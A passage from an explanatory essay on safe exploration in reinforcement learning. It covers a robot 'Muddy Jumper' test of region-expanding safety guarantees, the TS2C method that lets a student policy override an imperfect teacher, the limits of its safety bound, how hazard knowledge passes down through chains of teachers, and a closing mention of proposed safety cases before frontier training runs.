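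In one test, Muddy Jumper, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm from −3 to 3 and gets muddier further out, until at 9 in either direction the robot is permanently stuck. The correct value of L is 3. Suppose a jump of 3 units back from position 3 is known to land at 0. The same jump from position 4, 1 unit further out, must then land within L × 1 = 3 units of 0. That range is inside the starting region, so position 4 is safe. If the mirror-image jump from −3 is also known, the safe region grows to between −4 and 4.

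The robot can now repeat the calculation with the larger region. This extends the limit to 4.33, then 4.44, and eventually almost to 4.5. To get further, it has to make new jumps from its new positions and learn from them.

The guarantee depends on L. If someone had estimated it at 1, the same known jumps would have extended the safe region to 6 and then to 9, where the robot can no longer move. An estimate that is too high keeps the robot safe but slows it down.

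In this test, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions. Bıyık and colleagues' robot stayed safe and extended its region more efficiently than the alternatives, because it chose the jumps that would reduce its uncertainty the most per action. The results were less clear-cut in a second test on hilly ground, where random jumps were so short that they caused no accidents and no method found the whole safe region within 600 actions. Both tests used simulated one-dimensional worlds, and the amount of boundary to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

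The proof assumes that the starting region is safe. If the teacher in rubber boots includes D3, where the live cable is, the robot will treat D3 as safe without checking and may be destroyed there. Even before that happens, the program may wrongly approve another square because the robot can always get back to D3 from it.

Hazards outside the starting region can also cause problems. The turtle eggs at C3 do not stop the robot from returning, so C3 counts as safe even if the robot crushes them. No value of L works for the well because its edge is sharp, which was also a problem under local generalisation. Mud suits the method because it thickens gradually.

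### Letting the student disagree with its teacher

A student with an imperfect teacher might at least avoid copying the teacher's faults. In EGPO, the expert takes over when the student chooses an action that the expert would be unlikely to choose. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) proves that under a rule of this kind, the combined performance of teacher and student cannot rise far above the teacher's own. In the paper's example, a cautious teacher follows a slow vehicle and stops the student whenever it tries to overtake.

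Their method, TS2C, compares results instead of actions. The teacher takes over in state s if

V(s) − Q(s, a) > ε,

where V(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher drives from here on, and Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the student takes its action a and the teacher drives afterwards. Suppose V is 50 and ε is 5. If overtaking is worth 52, the student may go ahead, although the teacher would not have done it. If steering towards a barrier is worth 35, the difference is 15 and the teacher takes over.

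Several neural networks estimate these values. The teacher also takes over when their estimates differ too much, because a large difference suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. The student is penalised for the step before each intervention, as in RLIF, so it learns to need the teacher less.

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 new ones for testing. They used teachers of high, medium and low skill. The student learned to drive well within 200,000 steps whichever teacher it had, and it outperformed the weaker teachers. Under EGPO and another earlier method, the weaker teachers limited the student's performance. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures in total during training than either method.

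The paper's abstract describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's own performance, which seems too strong. To include safety, Xue and colleagues subtract η times the cost from the reward, so η sets how much safety matters. They then prove that

training cost ≤ teacher's cost + (1 − β)ε / (η(1 − γ)) + (gain in reward over the teacher) / η.

Here β measures how much the teacher intervenes and γ is the discount on future rewards. If the teacher's harm is 2, ε = 0.1, η = 5, γ = 0.99, the gain is 20 and the teacher hardly intervenes, the limit on the student's harm is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The student could cause four times as much harm as its teacher without breaking the guarantee. A teacher that often crashes also raises the limit directly.

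As with other methods that rely on a cost signal, this calculation would omit an unmarked hazard. TS2C also drops Kosoy's requirement that the teacher be safe in every action, and relies on value estimates instead. On the island, this could remove some accidental protection. Under EGPO's rule, a teacher that never drives to C4 would usually stop the student from going there, even if it had no information about the well. Under TS2C's rule, the same teacher would let the student try C4 if the shortcut had a high estimated value, unless the square was unfamiliar enough for the networks to disagree.

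The teachers in the main experiments were programs that Xue and colleagues had saved at different stages of ordinary trial-and-error training. These programs had learned to drive with no teacher to stop them from crashing. TS2C shows that a student can outperform a mediocre teacher, but the teacher still learned what was dangerous from accidents in a simulator.

### Where the line of teachers begins

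None of these systems requires every teacher to have learned safely from another one, which would make it impossible to train the first teacher. SaGui's guide and TS2C's teachers learned in settings where their accidents did no damage. Bıyık and colleagues' robot starts with a region and a value of L that it has to accept without checking. ReQueST uses human judgement and a world model that somebody supplied or trained on real experience.

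Human judgement often depends on earlier harm too. People know that wells are dangerous partly because others have fallen into them. But people can also reason about causes. Someone who has never seen a cable under sand, or heard of an accident with one, can still work out that a robot shouldn't touch it. People can therefore warn about some accidents before they have ever happened, although they may miss other dangers, such as rotten boards.

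So the regress ends, and the harm at its beginning can be small compared with the harm it prevents. The more serious problem is that later teachers inherit the gaps in the original knowledge. If nobody at the start knows about the well, later teachers won't know about it either unless a sensor, a near-miss or an accident reveals it. Teachers can also fail to pass on what they know. If each teacher passed on 98% of the hazards it knew and nobody learned of any new ones, the fifth student would know about only 90% of the original list.

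Some developers of the most advanced AI systems now want people to examine the safety evidence before training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is still working towards making these as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power. Reviewers have to judge whether the sandbox is closed and whether the agent's practice resembles its later work. They can ask for more evidence about the risks they think of, but they may not think of every risk.
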